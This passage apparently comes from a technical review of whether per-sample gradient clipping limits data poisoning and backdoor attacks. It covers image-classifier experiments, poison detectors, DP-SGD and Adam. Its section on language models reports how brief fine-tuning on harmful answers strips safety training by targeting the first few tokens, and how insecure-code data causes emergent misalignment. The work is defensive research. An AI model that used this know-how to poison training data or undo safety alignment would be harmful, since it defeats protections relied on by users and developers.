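Hong and colleagues compare the mean poison gradient with the mean clean gradient, and this comparison also depends on the state of training. If training reaches a point where the total loss is no longer changing, all the gradients sum to zero, ignoring any penalty on large weights. The poison and clean sums are then exact opposites, so unless both are zero, the two means have a cosine of −1 whatever the attack. Real training only approximates such a point, but a cosine near −1 late in retraining may still partly reflect this balance rather than a conflict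 between individual samples. At the start of retraining on familiar data, the clean mean can be close to zero, which makes its direction sensitive to small changes.

*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) compares poisons with the rest of their labelled class, using gradients with respect to a layer's outputs instead of its parameters. In the class the attacker has chosen, these gradients point in a wider range of directions than in other classes, and the poisons' gradients separate from those of the clean samples. This could happen even if the poisons' gradients were nearly perpendicular to the mean clean gradient.

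Poisons can also differ from one another. Patched images with one label share a large part of their gradients, but Yang and colleagues found that the effective poisons in gradient matching moved away from their own class and from each other. A defender who looks for a tight cluster of gradients could therefore miss them.

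## Measurements of poison gradients

The claim that poisoned samples produce larger gradients that point in a different direction from clean ones comes from three experiments that Hong and colleagues ran on Fashion-MNIST. Their results broadly fit the theory, but they compared average gradients, while clipping acts on individual ones. Later researchers have measured the gradients of individual samples, and several found harmful data without using gradient size.

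### Three experiments on clothing images

In the first experiment, Hong and colleagues trained a linear model from scratch to tell dresses from coats. They used 5,400 clean images of each and, as poisons, 100 of the dresses overlaid with coats. In the second, they took a small neural network that had already learned all ten categories and retrained it on the full training set of 60,000 images plus the same 100 poisons. In the third, they started from the same trained network but used the images with white squares as poisons, equal in number to 1% of the training set.

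In both experiments with blended images, the poison gradients were larger than the clean ones and had a negative cosine similarity with them. The magnitude ratio was higher in retraining. Both measures fluctuated during training when the coat was faint and became steadier when it was stronger. In retraining, a stronger coat also raised the ratio and moved the cosine similarity toward −1, as expected from the residual.

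The patched images gave similar results in the early epochs. By the end of retraining, both the ratio and the cosine had moved toward zero. A ratio of 1 means equal lengths, so a ratio near zero means the poison gradients had become the shorter ones.

### The length of an average and the average of lengths

Hong and colleagues averaged the gradients of each group over an epoch and treated each average as an estimate of an individual gradient. But opposing gradients cancel, so an averaged gradient can be much shorter than the individual gradients typically are.

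Suppose that 100 clean samples have gradients of length 1, of which 51 point right and 49 point left. Their average has a length of only 0.02. Ten poisons have gradients that all point up, so nothing cancels among them:

| Length of each poison gradient | Ratio of the two averages | Ratio of individual lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.5 |

In the first row, clipping at a length of 1 halves the poison gradients and leaves the clean ones unchanged. This helps, but much less than the ratio of 100 suggests. In the second row, the ratio of 25 is misleading because each poison gradient is half as long as a clean one. Any threshold low enough to shorten the poison gradients would cut every clean gradient by more than half.

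The Fashion-MNIST experiments have the same imbalance between poisons and clean samples. All the poisons in an experiment share one label, and the pixel values and the features in this network's last hidden layer are never negative, so the poisons' last-layer gradients can't oppose one another. Clean samples have two labels in the first experiment and ten in the others, so their gradients can cancel.

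The cancellation becomes almost complete as training settles. Let $N_c$ and $N_p$ be the numbers of clean samples and poisons, and $\bar g_c$ and $\bar g_p$ their average gradients over an epoch. With plain gradient descent, the model's total movement during that epoch is

$$\theta_{\text{start}} - \theta_{\text{end}} = \frac{\eta}{B}\left(N_c\,\bar g_c + N_p\,\bar g_p\right).$$

If the parameters end the epoch about where they began, the bracket is close to zero, and $\bar g_c \approx -(N_p/N_c)\,\bar g_p$. Unless both averages are zero, the cosine is then −1 and the magnitude ratio is $N_c/N_p$. This ratio is 108 in the first experiment and 600 in the second, regardless of the magnitudes of the individual gradients. The equation is not exact for Adam, which the first experiment used, but the gradients there also sum to zero once the total loss has stopped changing.

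At that point, the result does not depend on the images being poisoned. Comparing the average gradient of 100 clean images with that of the other 10,800 would also give a ratio of 108 and a cosine of −1.

A later experiment by Hong and colleagues suggests that this effect influenced their earlier measurements. They trained the same kind of linear model on 10,800 clean samples and 4,320 poisons, once with randomly flipped labels and once with a much stronger attack. The first attack reduced the model's accuracy by about 3% and the second by about 18%, but the average magnitude ratios were almost identical, at 2.527 and 2.497. Both are close to 2.5, the ratio of clean samples to poisons. If the researchers computed these ratios the same way as the earlier ones, the results probably reflect the sizes of the two groups much more than the properties of individual poisons.

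Cancellation does not explain all of these results. At exact balance, the ratio would be the same for a faintly blended coat as for a strongly blended one, so the effect of blending provides information about the poisons. The result for patches is also hard to attribute to cancellation. With 600 poisons among 60,000 clean images, balance would push the ratio toward 100 and the cosine toward −1, but both moved toward zero. Since the patched images' last-layer gradients can't cancel one another, their short average is good evidence that the individual gradients in that layer were short too.

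Hong and colleagues retrained a model that sorts shopping records into 100 classes, with a single poison in the data. Over 50 epochs, the ratio of the poison gradient's length to the length of the averaged clean gradient was 7.46 on average. With only one poison, there were no other poison gradients to cancel against. Clean gradients can partly cancel when averaged, so their average can be shorter than the typical individual gradient but not longer. The poison's gradient was therefore at most about 7.5 times the average length of individual clean gradients, and possibly much less.

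A researcher would have to record the length of each sample's gradient before averaging to predict the effect of clipping, and then count how many poisoned and clean samples have gradients longer than the threshold. Per-sample clipping already requires these lengths, so recording them adds little work.

### The poisons that make an attack succeed

Even a good measurement of individual lengths would give every poison equal weight, even though many contribute nothing to the attack. Yang and colleagues tried different combinations of 500 poisons, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, to find the smallest subset that made the attack succeed. They call these poisons effective. If the trainer removes them, the attack fails even with all the others still in the data.

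When the model was trained from scratch, only about 8% of the poisons, or 40 images, were effective. In transfer learning, where the trainer keeps the earlier layers fixed and trains a new last layer, about 90% were. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of parameters involved. An attacker may change each pixel only slightly, so few images can be made to match a gradient over the whole network, while matching the gradient of one layer is much easier. The experiments also seem to have used different attacks, with gradient matching for training from scratch and Bullseye Polytope, which places the poisons' features around those of the target, for transfer learning. The two percentages therefore don't isolate the effect of freezing the layers.

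The effective poisons were not the samples the model fitted worst. Yang and colleagues tried dropping the samples with the highest loss during training, and separately those with the lowest confidence, using several cut-offs. Both rules discarded many clean images and failed to eliminate the effective poisons, in transfer learning and in training from scratch.

The effective poisons were distinguished by their isolation in gradient space, both from their own class and from one another. Their gradients all approached the one the attacker wanted, but each poison had started from a different image. Yang and colleagues used this isolation in a defence called EPIC. At intervals during training, EPIC picks a set of central samples in each class, assigns every other sample to the central one with the nearest gradient, and drops any central sample that has no others assigned to it. Across 100 data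 sets poisoned by gradient matching, EPIC reduced the attack's success rate from 45% to 1%, while test accuracy fell from 95% to 90%.

EPIC measures the distance between gradients, so a very long gradient is far from all the others regardless of its direction. A gradient's isolation could therefore partly reflect its length. But if length were the main cause, removing the samples with the highest loss should have worked better than it did.

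These results weaken the first premise of the argument for clipping. Images with a high loss usually have long gradients, so a threshold that shortens only the longest gradients would probably affect many clean images and miss many effective poisons. The evidence is indirect, because loss is only a rough guide to gradient length. Yang and colleagues suggest that an image makes an effective poison when small changes can push it into a region where the loss varies sharply. Such an image might have a longer gradient than its loss suggests.

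### Harmful answers in language models

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, but a small amount of further training on harmful answers can undo it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model, on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and measured the loss and gradient length at each token of the answers.

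Both measurements were much larger for the first few tokens than for the rest. The share of harmful test requests that the model answered rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Each batch had 64 samples, so six updates took fewer than four passes through the 100 samples.

This pattern comes from the size of the residual at each token. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96% of the harmful test requests. It therefore gave very little probability to a first token such as "Sure", and training on that token produced a residual close to the maximum. The model gave later tokens much higher probability, because safety training had changed its predictions mainly at the start of the answer. Even without fine-tuning, the model continued with harmful content 42% of the time when Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens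 of a harmful answer.

In a second set of runs, they tested whether these early tokens matter for the attack. They changed the loss so that the model could not easily move away from its original predictions, with the tightest limits on the first five tokens. Fine-tuning on the harmful pairs then raised the success rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) locates the important tokens differently, by comparing the probabilities a model gives each token before and after safety training and selecting the tokens with the largest differences.

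Qi and colleagues averaged lengths, so cancellation does not affect their result. But they measured single tokens, and per-sample clipping acts on the gradient of a whole answer. Suppose a harmful answer has 200 tokens, of which the first five have residuals of length 1.4 and the rest 0.2. If the token gradients are perpendicular and the features equally long, the length of the sample's gradient is proportional to

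$$\sqrt{5 \times 1.4^2 + 195 \times 0.2^2} \approx 4.2.$$

A clean answer with 200 residuals of 0.2 has a gradient length of about 2.8. The harmful answer's gradient is seven times as long as the clean answer's at the first token but only 1.5 times as long for the whole sample. If the clean residuals were 0.3 instead, the two samples would have gradients of about the same length.

Answer length also affects the gradient norm. Under the same assumptions, a longer answer has a larger norm if training sums the token losses and a smaller one if it averages them. A measured difference between harmful and clean samples can therefore come partly from their difference in length.

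Harmless data can have a similar effect on safety. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on summaries of conversations, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. They suggest that the early tokens may contribute here too. Because no attacker has altered this data, a defence that looks for poisoned samples would find none.

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradient lengths of whole samples, which is closer to what matters for clipping. The paper considers a company that trains a model to refuse harmful requests and then lets customers fine-tune it on their own data. After standard safety training, harmful samples had longer gradients than harmless ones at the start of fine-tuning, but the paper's own version of safety training reversed this order.

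One defence trains the model to refuse and also penalises it wherever a small step on harmful examples would sharply reduce the loss on them. The loss on a harmful answer stays high, but its slope becomes small. In $g = J^\top r$, the residual $r$ is still large, but training has changed the Jacobian $J$ so that the gradient $g$ is small. Clipping would add little protection to such a model, because any threshold would affect the harmless samples first.

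Developers can also train a model so that gradients on harmful data oppose gradients on ordinary data, as *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) demonstrates. Fine-tuning such a model on harmful answers also damages its general abilities. Across the layers examined, the two kinds of gradient, projected onto a plane, were more than 90 degrees apart. Because the model was trained to have this property, the result does not show that harmful and ordinary gradients conflict in other models.

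### How evenly a gradient spreads

GradSentry, the filter that Zhao and colleagues built for language models, treats the gradient of the output layer as a matrix and breaks it into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value. It keeps the 16 largest, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_{16}$, divides each by their sum to get a share $p_j$, and computes

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j.$$

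The score is 0 if the whole gradient lies in one direction and 1 if the gradient is equally strong in all 16 directions. Scaling the gradient multiplies every singular value by the same factor and leaves each one's share of the total unchanged, so clipping a sample's gradient would not change its score.

The filter caught every poisoned sample in tests of four kinds of trigger on four question-answering data sets, with one sample in ten poisoned. It still caught them all when Zhao and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 1% to 90%. On data with no poisoned samples, the filter wrongly removed about 3% of samples on average, and 11% on its worst data set.

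They attribute the poisons' higher scores to the double task of each poison, but a simpler explanation is that the score may largely reflect the number of unexpected tokens. Each token contributes one residual multiplied by one feature vector, so a single unexpected token adds only one direction to the gradient. Every poisoned answer ended with an invitation to click on a link, which adds a run of unexpected tokens to what is often a short answer. Eight equally strong directions give a score of exactly 0.75, close to the best cut-off on three of the four data sets.

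Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who, knowing about the filter, adds ordinary text to the question and more of the correct answer to the response. The filter still caught every poisoned sample, but these samples kept the same ending. Replacing a one-word answer with another would be a harder test. The score would be useless for an image classifier, because each image involves only one prediction, so its last-layer gradient always has a single direction.

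How well gradients separated poisoned samples from clean ones depended heavily on the layer. Zhao and colleagues compared cut-offs using the F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned samples caught with the share of removed samples that were poisoned. The best possible F1 was 99.9% for the output layer but only 67% for the best of the LoRA adapters they tried. LoRA adapters are small matrices that many trainers add to a language model and adjust while leaving the original parameters fixed. When only the adapters are trained, clipping acts on their gradients, so a difference that is obvious in the output layer may be much weaker in the gradients being clipped.

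### Tracing harmful behaviour by direction

Some training data makes a model behave badly in ways that no single sample demonstrates. For example, language models fine-tuned to write insecure code can begin to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether gradients reveal the connection between the training data and this behavior.

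One study used two models, one from the Qwen family and one from Mistral, that other researchers had already fine-tuned on insecure code. The researchers collected harmful answers that each model gave to questions unrelated to code. They computed a compressed gradient for each of these answers and for each of 6,000 samples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched samples of secure code. Each code sample's score was the average similarity between its gradient and those of the harmful answers.

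The results are reported as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen insecure sample scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral, so the link was weak in Qwen and strong in Mistral. The similarity formula is based on the dot product, so gradient length may have contributed to the scores unless the gradients were rescaled first.

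The signal appeared only after the models had been trained on insecure code. Before that training, the AUC was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral, so a defender who screened the code with the original models would have learned almost nothing. By the time the signal was clear, the models had already learned to write insecure code, so the insecure samples probably had small residuals and fairly short gradients. Gradient length would have been a poor way to identify them at that stage.

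The signal also depended on the model. When Reddy and colleagues compared the code gradients with harmful answers written by the other model, the AUC for Mistral fell only slightly, to 0.832. For Qwen it fell to 0.247, so secure code usually scored higher than insecure code. No attacker wrote the insecure code to exploit this effect, so the results are evidence about harmful training data in general and only indirectly about poisons.

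In a second experiment, Reddy and colleagues used gradient direction to filter data before training. They used a small Qwen model to score 939,343 samples from Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning data set, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers. They then removed the top 20% and trained three other models on the rest. For one of these, a larger Qwen model, 37% of attempts to break its safety training with an optimised string of characters succeeded, compared with 47.7% after training on the full data. The success rate was 47.3% when a language model chose which 20% to remove by reading the text. Many of the samples that the gradient method removed looked harmless, such as simple arithmetic stories and failed attempts to run code.

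All these training runs clipped each batch's averaged gradient to a maximum length of 1. This clipping can shrink an update, but it scales down every sample's contribution by the same factor.

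## How clipping changes the poisons' share of an update

Clipping lowers the poisons' share of an update only if the training program shortens each sample's gradient before averaging. Most programs, including those that train large language models, clip after averaging. This shortens the whole update but leaves the poisons' share unchanged.

### Two measures of the share

One measure compares lengths. If $P$ is the set of poisons in a batch, their share of the summed gradient length is

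$$s = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} \|g_i\|}{\sum_{i} \|g_i\|}.$$

This measure ignores direction, so a group of samples whose gradients cancel each other can account for most of the summed length but have little effect on the update.

The tilt accounts for cancellation. It is the angle between the sum of the clean gradients, $G_c$, and the sum of all the gradients, $G_c + G_p$. At 0 degrees, the poisons don't change the direction of the update. At 90 degrees, a small step no longer lowers the clean loss, and beyond 90 degrees such a step raises it.

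### Per-sample clipping

Per-sample clipping multiplies each gradient by a factor that depends on its length and on a clipping threshold $C$:

$$\bar g_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right).$$

A gradient no longer than $C$ keeps its length, and any longer gradient ends up exactly $C$ long. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) states the rule in this form. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, divide by $\max(1, \|g_i\|/C)$, which gives the same result. One training step then looks like this:

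```
total = 0
for each sample in the batch:
    g = gradient of the loss on this sample
    g = g * min(1, C / length(g))
    total = total + g
parameters = parameters - learning_rate * total / batch_size
```

Suppose a batch contains 99 clean samples and one poison. The model already fits the clean samples well, so each has a gradient of length 0.05. These lengths add up to 4.95, but the gradients partly cancel, so their sum has a length of 0.99. The poison's gradient has a length of 0.95 and is perpendicular to that sum.

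Without clipping, the poison accounts for $0.95/5.90$, or 16%, of the summed length. The tilt is $\arctan(0.95/0.99)$, or 44 degrees.

| Per-sample threshold | Length of poison gradient | Share of summed length | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 16% | 44° |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.9% | 11° |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1% | 3° |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% | 3° |

A threshold of 0.2 shortens only the poison's gradient. A threshold of 0.05 makes the poison's gradient the same length as each clean sample's. Lowering the threshold further shortens all 100 gradients equally, so neither measure improves. A poison whose gradient reaches the threshold $C$ keeps at least $1/B$ of the summed length, where $B$ is the batch size, because no other gradient can be longer than $C$. How close a trainer can get to this limit in practice depends on how much the clean samples lose from clipping.

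Clipping multiplies the poison's gradient by a positive factor, so that gradient keeps its direction. The direction of the summed gradient changes because one of the vectors in it is now shorter. At a threshold of 0.05, the poison still pushes the model in the direction the attacker chose, but its gradient is one nineteenth of its unclipped size.

Clipping also helps when the poison's gradient opposes the clean samples' gradients. If the cosine similarity between the poison's gradient and the sum of the clean gradients is −0.74, the unclipped poison cancels 71% of the clean samples' progress in the direction of that sum. Clipping reduces this to 15% at a threshold of 0.2 and 4% at 0.05.

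The tilt depends on the clean gradients as much as on the poison's gradient. If the clean gradients cancelled more completely and summed to 0.05 instead of 0.99, the tilt would be 45 degrees even with a threshold of 0.05. Such cancellation is likely when a model is retrained on data it has already fitted. Clipping then limits how far the poison moves the model in one step, but the poison still strongly affects the direction of that step.

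### Clipping the averaged gradient

Batch clipping applies the same formula to the average of all the gradients. In the worked example, the average gradient has a length of about 0.0137. Clipping it to 0.005 multiplies the clean samples' contribution and the poison's by the same factor, 0.36, so the tilt stays at 44 degrees.

Trainers use batch clipping to keep an occasional very large gradient from destabilising the model. Abadi and colleagues write that clipping after averaging is usually enough for this. *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees* (Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-3 and LLaMA among the language models trained with gradient clipping. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample training program that clips each batch's gradient to a length of 1.

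Batch clipping may seldom take effect. When Nobile and Grohs (2026) trained an image classifier with a clipping threshold of 15 in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, batch clipping shortened only about 0.13% of the averaged gradients. A single poison is unlikely to trigger it, because in a batch of 512 texts, one text would need a gradient of length about 512 to bring the average up to a threshold of 1 by itself.

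Some trainers could clip at a point between these two. When a batch doesn't fit in memory, the program processes it in pieces, adds up their gradients and then updates the parameters. Nobile and Grohs found that guides to this technique generally advise clipping only once, after the last piece. They instead clipped each piece's gradient while training a small GPT-2 model, with 64 pieces of eight texts per batch. The final loss on held-out text was lower by less than 0.01 at all three learning rates they tried, and the change added almost no computing time.

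They did not test poisons, but the worked batch suggests that clipping each piece could help. Suppose the program splits the 100 samples into ten pieces of ten, and the clean gradients cancel to the same degree in each. If it clips each piece's summed gradient to 0.2, it shortens only the sum from the piece that contains the poison. The tilt falls to 12 degrees, nearly as low as with per-sample clipping at the same threshold. But the nine clean samples in the same piece as the poison lose four-fifths of their influence on that update.

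The main reason not to clip every sample is that it slows training. A normal training program needs only the sum of the gradients, not each one separately. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide to private training, identifies computing the separate gradients as the slowest part of the process. Newer methods find each gradient's length without storing the gradient. In the last layer, for instance, the length is the residual's length times the feature vector's. Nobile and Grohs used such a method to train their image classifier, and per-sample clipping still took 162 minutes, compared with 122 for batch clipping. It also raised test accuracy from 58.8% to 64.6%, which justified the extra time, but for GPT-2 the extra time outweighed the gain.

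### Other ways to limit a gradient

Coordinate-wise clipping limits each entry of the gradient separately, which can change the gradient's direction. For example, the gradient $(-12, -5)$ has a length of 13. Per-sample clipping to a length of 5 gives about $(-4.6, -1.9)$, which points the same way. Limiting each entry to between −5 and 5 gives $(-5, -5)$, which points 22 degrees away from the original. Coordinate-wise clipping also limits total length much more loosely. With a million parameters, a limit of 0.001 on each entry still allows a gradient of length 1.

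Abadi and colleagues clip each layer's gradient separately, so they can use different thresholds for different layers. This too can change the direction of a sample's gradient, because clipping may shrink the layers' gradients by different factors.

Normalising gives every sample's gradient the same length, so it lengthens short gradients as well as shortening long ones. In the worked batch this has the same result as clipping at 0.05, because all the clean gradients are equally long. But if the poison's gradient had a length of 0.01, normalising would increase its share of the summed length from 0.2% to 1%, while clipping at 0.05 would leave that share unchanged. Normalised SGD, which Nobile and Grohs compare with their own method, rescales only the averaged gradient, so it doesn't change any sample's share.

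Deleting a poison reduces its share to zero, but the defender first has to find it. If the defender deletes a clean sample by mistake, the tilt in the worked batch stays at 44 degrees. Hong and colleagues prefer clipping partly because methods that delete outliers rely on assumptions about the data or the attack, which can fail when poisons resemble clean samples. Clipping doesn't need such assumptions, but it always leaves the poisons some influence.

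### DP-SGD

Hong and colleagues did not write their own clipping program. They used differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, an algorithm for protecting the privacy of people whose data a model learns from. In Abadi and colleagues' version, each step has five parts:

1. Draw a random batch.
2. Compute the gradient of each sample.
3. Clip each gradient to length $C$.
4. Add the gradients together, add random noise to the sum, and divide by the batch size.
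5. Move the parameters in the opposite direction.

The noise is a separate random number for each parameter, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma C$. The multiplier $\sigma$ sets the strength of the privacy protection. The noise is proportional to $C$ because it has to hide the largest contribution any one sample can make.

This noise can be much longer than the gradients. In a model with a million parameters, with $C = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 1$, the noise vector has a typical length of $0.05 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 50$, compared with 0.99 for the clean sum in the worked batch. Training can still make progress because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and largely averages out, while the clean gradients point in similar directions from step to step.

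A poison pushes the model in a consistent direction from step to step. Noise added to the clipped gradients has a mean of zero, so it doesn't change the expected update. It makes the poison's effect harder to predict but doesn't reduce the poison's average share.

### What happens when Adam rescales the result

The calculations so far assume plain gradient descent, but Adam can undo some of the effect of clipping. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and it moves the parameter by about $\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$. If clipping halves every gradient, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both halve and the step stays the same.

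This matters most for parameters where only the poison has a nonzero gradient. Suppose the clean sum in the worked batch is nonzero for only one parameter, and the poison's gradient is nonzero only for another. In its first step, Adam moves both parameters by the learning rate $\eta$, because $m/\sqrt{v}$ is 1 or −1 for each. The tilt is therefore 45 degrees at any clipping threshold, and also without clipping.

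The problem persists over repeated training. If the poison appears in one batch out of 100, its parameter moves on average about a tenth as far per step as the clean parameter, whatever the clipping threshold. Under plain gradient descent with a threshold of 0.05, it would move about 1/2,000 as far.

This case is extreme because most parameters also receive gradients from clean samples. Those gradients keep $v$ large, so shortening the poison's gradient does reduce its effect on those parameters. But a white square in a corner that is black in all the clean images comes close to the extreme, because the clean gradients for the first-layer weights attached to those pixels are zero. Hong and colleagues' tests with flipped labels used a version of Adam with clipping, so the simple share calculation doesn't apply exactly to those tests.

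### Clipping as a change of loss

For some simple models, clipping every gradient is equivalent to training with a different loss function. In linear regression, the model predicts $x \cdot \theta$ and the loss is half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}e^2$, where $e = y - x \cdot \theta$. The gradient has length $|e|\,\|x\|$, so clipping takes effect when $|e|$ exceeds $C/\|x\|$.

Brown, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024), in *Private Gradient Descent for Linear Regression*, explain that the clipped gradient is exactly the gradient of a Huber loss:

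$$\ell(e) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{2}e^2 & \text{if } |e| \le b, \\ b\left(|e| - \frac{1}{2}b\right) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad b = \frac{C}{\|x\|}.$$

The loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so its slope levels off at a nonzero value as the error grows.

The simplest regression has one parameter, $\theta$, which estimates a single number. Suppose 99 samples have the value 0 and one poison has the value 1,000. Without clipping, the squared error is smallest at the average, 10, and an attacker can move that estimate as far as they like by choosing a more extreme value. With each gradient clipped to length 1, the estimate settles at $\theta = 1/99$, where the 99 clean gradients, each of length $\theta$, balance the poison's gradient of length 1. A poison with the value 1,000,000 would have the same effect, because its gradient would also be clipped to length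 1.

The threshold $b$ is different for each sample, which makes clipping safer than the ordinary Huber loss. The gradient is the slope of the loss times the input $x$, and clipping limits the length of this product. The Huber loss has a fixed $b$ that limits only the slope, so a sample with a very long $x$ can still have a very long gradient.

In a classifier, the residual has length at most $\sqrt{2}$, so the usual loss already limits how much a wrong label can affect the gradient for a given input. Clipping lowers that limit. For a neural network, generally no loss function has gradients that exactly match the clipped ones, so the Huber loss is only a guide to how clipping behaves.

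### Why a limited pull does not make a model robust

In *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) proved that clipping can fail to protect a linear classifier against wrong labels. For any clipping threshold, there is a data set with two classes that a linear classifier could separate perfectly, but once some labels are flipped at random, the linear classifier with the lowest clipped loss does no better than guessing.

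The trouble comes from samples that are easy to classify. Suppose we have four training points with two features each, all in the positive class: $(1, 0)$, $(0.05, 0.25)$ and two copies of $(0.05, -0.05)$. A classifier that uses only the first feature gets all four right. We then flip the labels 45% of the time and train a logistic classifier, which classifies a point as positive if its weighted sum of features is above zero.

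A large weight on the first feature would make the model very confident about $(1, 0)$, so the loss would be high whenever that point had the wrong label. The best weight is therefore small, about 0.23. This adds only 0.01 to the scores of the other points, so the second feature largely decides them. The point $(0.05, 0.25)$ has the most influence on the second feature's weight and makes it positive, about 0.42. The two copies of $(0.05, -0.05)$ then get a score of about −0.01, and the model misclassifies both.

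The slopes in this example are all below 0.6, so a higher limit would change nothing. A lower limit changes the best weights, but the loss on a wrongly labeled sample still rises in a straight line as the model becomes more confident in a different label. According to Menon and colleagues, some other data set causes the same failure under the lower limit.

Their proof covers a worst case, and they expect less harm with real data and nonlinear models. It also concerns clipping the slope of the loss, which is equivalent to clipping the whole gradient only when all inputs have the same length. The difference matters in one of their demonstrations, where 50 outliers among 10,000 ordinary samples move the best parameter value to zero. Clipping the slope doesn't prevent this, because the clipped slope is still multiplied by the input, which is large for a distant outlier. Clipping each sample's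 whole gradient would limit the 50 outliers' combined gradient to a length of at most $50C$.

Menon and colleagues also trained a neural network on CIFAR-10 with some labels replaced at random. The table gives its accuracy on correctly labelled test images, in percent:

| Labels replaced | No clipping | Batch clipping | Clipping at the predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.4 | 88.3 | 91.6 |
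| 20% | 72.4 | 68.7 | 88.6 |
| 40% | 61.4 | 56.7 | 83.6 |
| 60% | 40.6 | 44.2 | 72.2 |

Batch clipping reduced accuracy in three of the four rows. But these figures are weak evidence about per-sample clipping, because batch clipping doesn't change any sample's share of the update.

### Clipping at the probabilities or the logits

The last column of the table shows Menon and colleagues' own remedy. If the model gives the label a probability $p$, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $p$ is $-1/p$, which is very steep when $p$ is small. They limit the size of this slope to a constant $\tau$. After passing back through the softmax function, this limit leaves the residual unchanged when $p$ is above $1/\tau$ and multiplies it by $\tau p$ when $p$ is lower.

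A wrong label's effect on the update therefore falls toward zero as the model becomes more confident that the label is wrong. In the ten-class example, the model gives the mislabelled image's label a probability of 0.0022, and the residual has length 1.40. With $\tau = 2$, the value Menon and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the residual shrinks to about 0.006, which is shorter than a typical clean sample's residual of 0.021. Per-sample clipping would leave the mislabelled image with a gradient at least as long as the clean sample's.

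Random label errors can provably do only limited damage under this loss. But the model also learns very little from a correct label to which it assigns low probability, such as that of an unusual clean image.

*Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (Wei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) clips the vector of logits instead. This leaves the model's preferred class unchanged but caps its confidence, which also caps the loss for any label. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels replaced at random, the method raised accuracy from 70.9% to 84.4%. Training with Menon and colleagues' loss reached only 74.1% accuracy in the same test, so the large advantage of their loss in the earlier experiment may depend on the network and settings.

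Ye, Wu and colleagues argue in *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) that no fixed threshold suits all of training, because the gradients of clean and mislabelled samples both change as the model learns. Their method uses each sample's loss to sort it as probably clean or probably mislabelled. It then adjusts the threshold to keep the ratio between the two groups' average clipped gradients near a chosen value. Across five kinds of label error on CIFAR-10, this method averaged 74.0% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for a fixed threshold.

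All these tests used accidental or random errors, which usually have a high loss. Clipping would not reduce the gradient of a poison whose label the model already assigns a high probability. The model assigns the partly altered fish's label a probability of 0.87, so Menon and colleagues' method with $\tau = 2$ would leave that image's gradient unchanged.

### One step and many steps

Under plain gradient descent, per-sample clipping gives a firm limit on what one sample can do directly in one step. The sample moves the parameters by at most

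$$\frac{\eta C}{B}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.04, batches of 100 and a clipping threshold of 1, one poison can directly move the model by at most 0.0004 per step. If training runs for 20 epochs and uses each sample once per epoch, a poison's direct contributions add up to at most 0.008. Two poisons whose gradients point in the same direction can move the model twice as far.

The poison also affects training indirectly, by changing the gradients of later clean samples. If two training runs start from the same model and use the same clean samples in the same order, but only one includes the poison, the two models differ slightly after the poison first appears. Every later clean sample then produces a slightly different gradient in each model, which can widen or narrow the gap between them.

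In a linear model with a convex loss, the gap doesn't grow if the learning rate is small enough. The loss that corresponds to clipping is convex too, so 0.008 also limits the total effect. A neural network's loss curves downward in some directions, and a gap can widen by itself along them. If it widened by 1% per step, it would be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps. Such growth rarely lasts because curvature changes during training, but it is hard to rule out in advance.

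Clipping provides a very loose limit here. Each averaged gradient has length at most $C$, so two runs can move apart by at most $2\eta C$ per step. With 60,000 images, 20 epochs take about 12,000 steps, so the total limit is $12{,}000 \times 2 \times 0.04 = 960$. This is 120,000 times the limit on the direct pushes.

Abadi and colleagues give a similar reason for controlling each sample's influence during training instead of adding noise to the finished model. In general, nobody has a useful limit on how much the final parameters depend on one sample. Clipping together with noise gives a limit of a different kind, on probabilities. If a training procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private, then for any set $S$ of possible final models and any two data sets $d$ and $d'$ that differ by one sample,

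$$\Pr[\text{model from } d \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{model from } d' \in S] + \delta.$$

The set $S$ could be all the models that make the error the attacker wants. This limit covers all of training, including the indirect effects. In one of Abadi and colleagues' examples, which uses batches of 1% of the data, a noise multiplier of 4 and 10,000 steps, $\varepsilon$ is 1.26 and $\delta$ is 0.00001. If a model trained without the poison had a 1% chance of making the error, adding the poison could raise that chance to at most about 3.5%.

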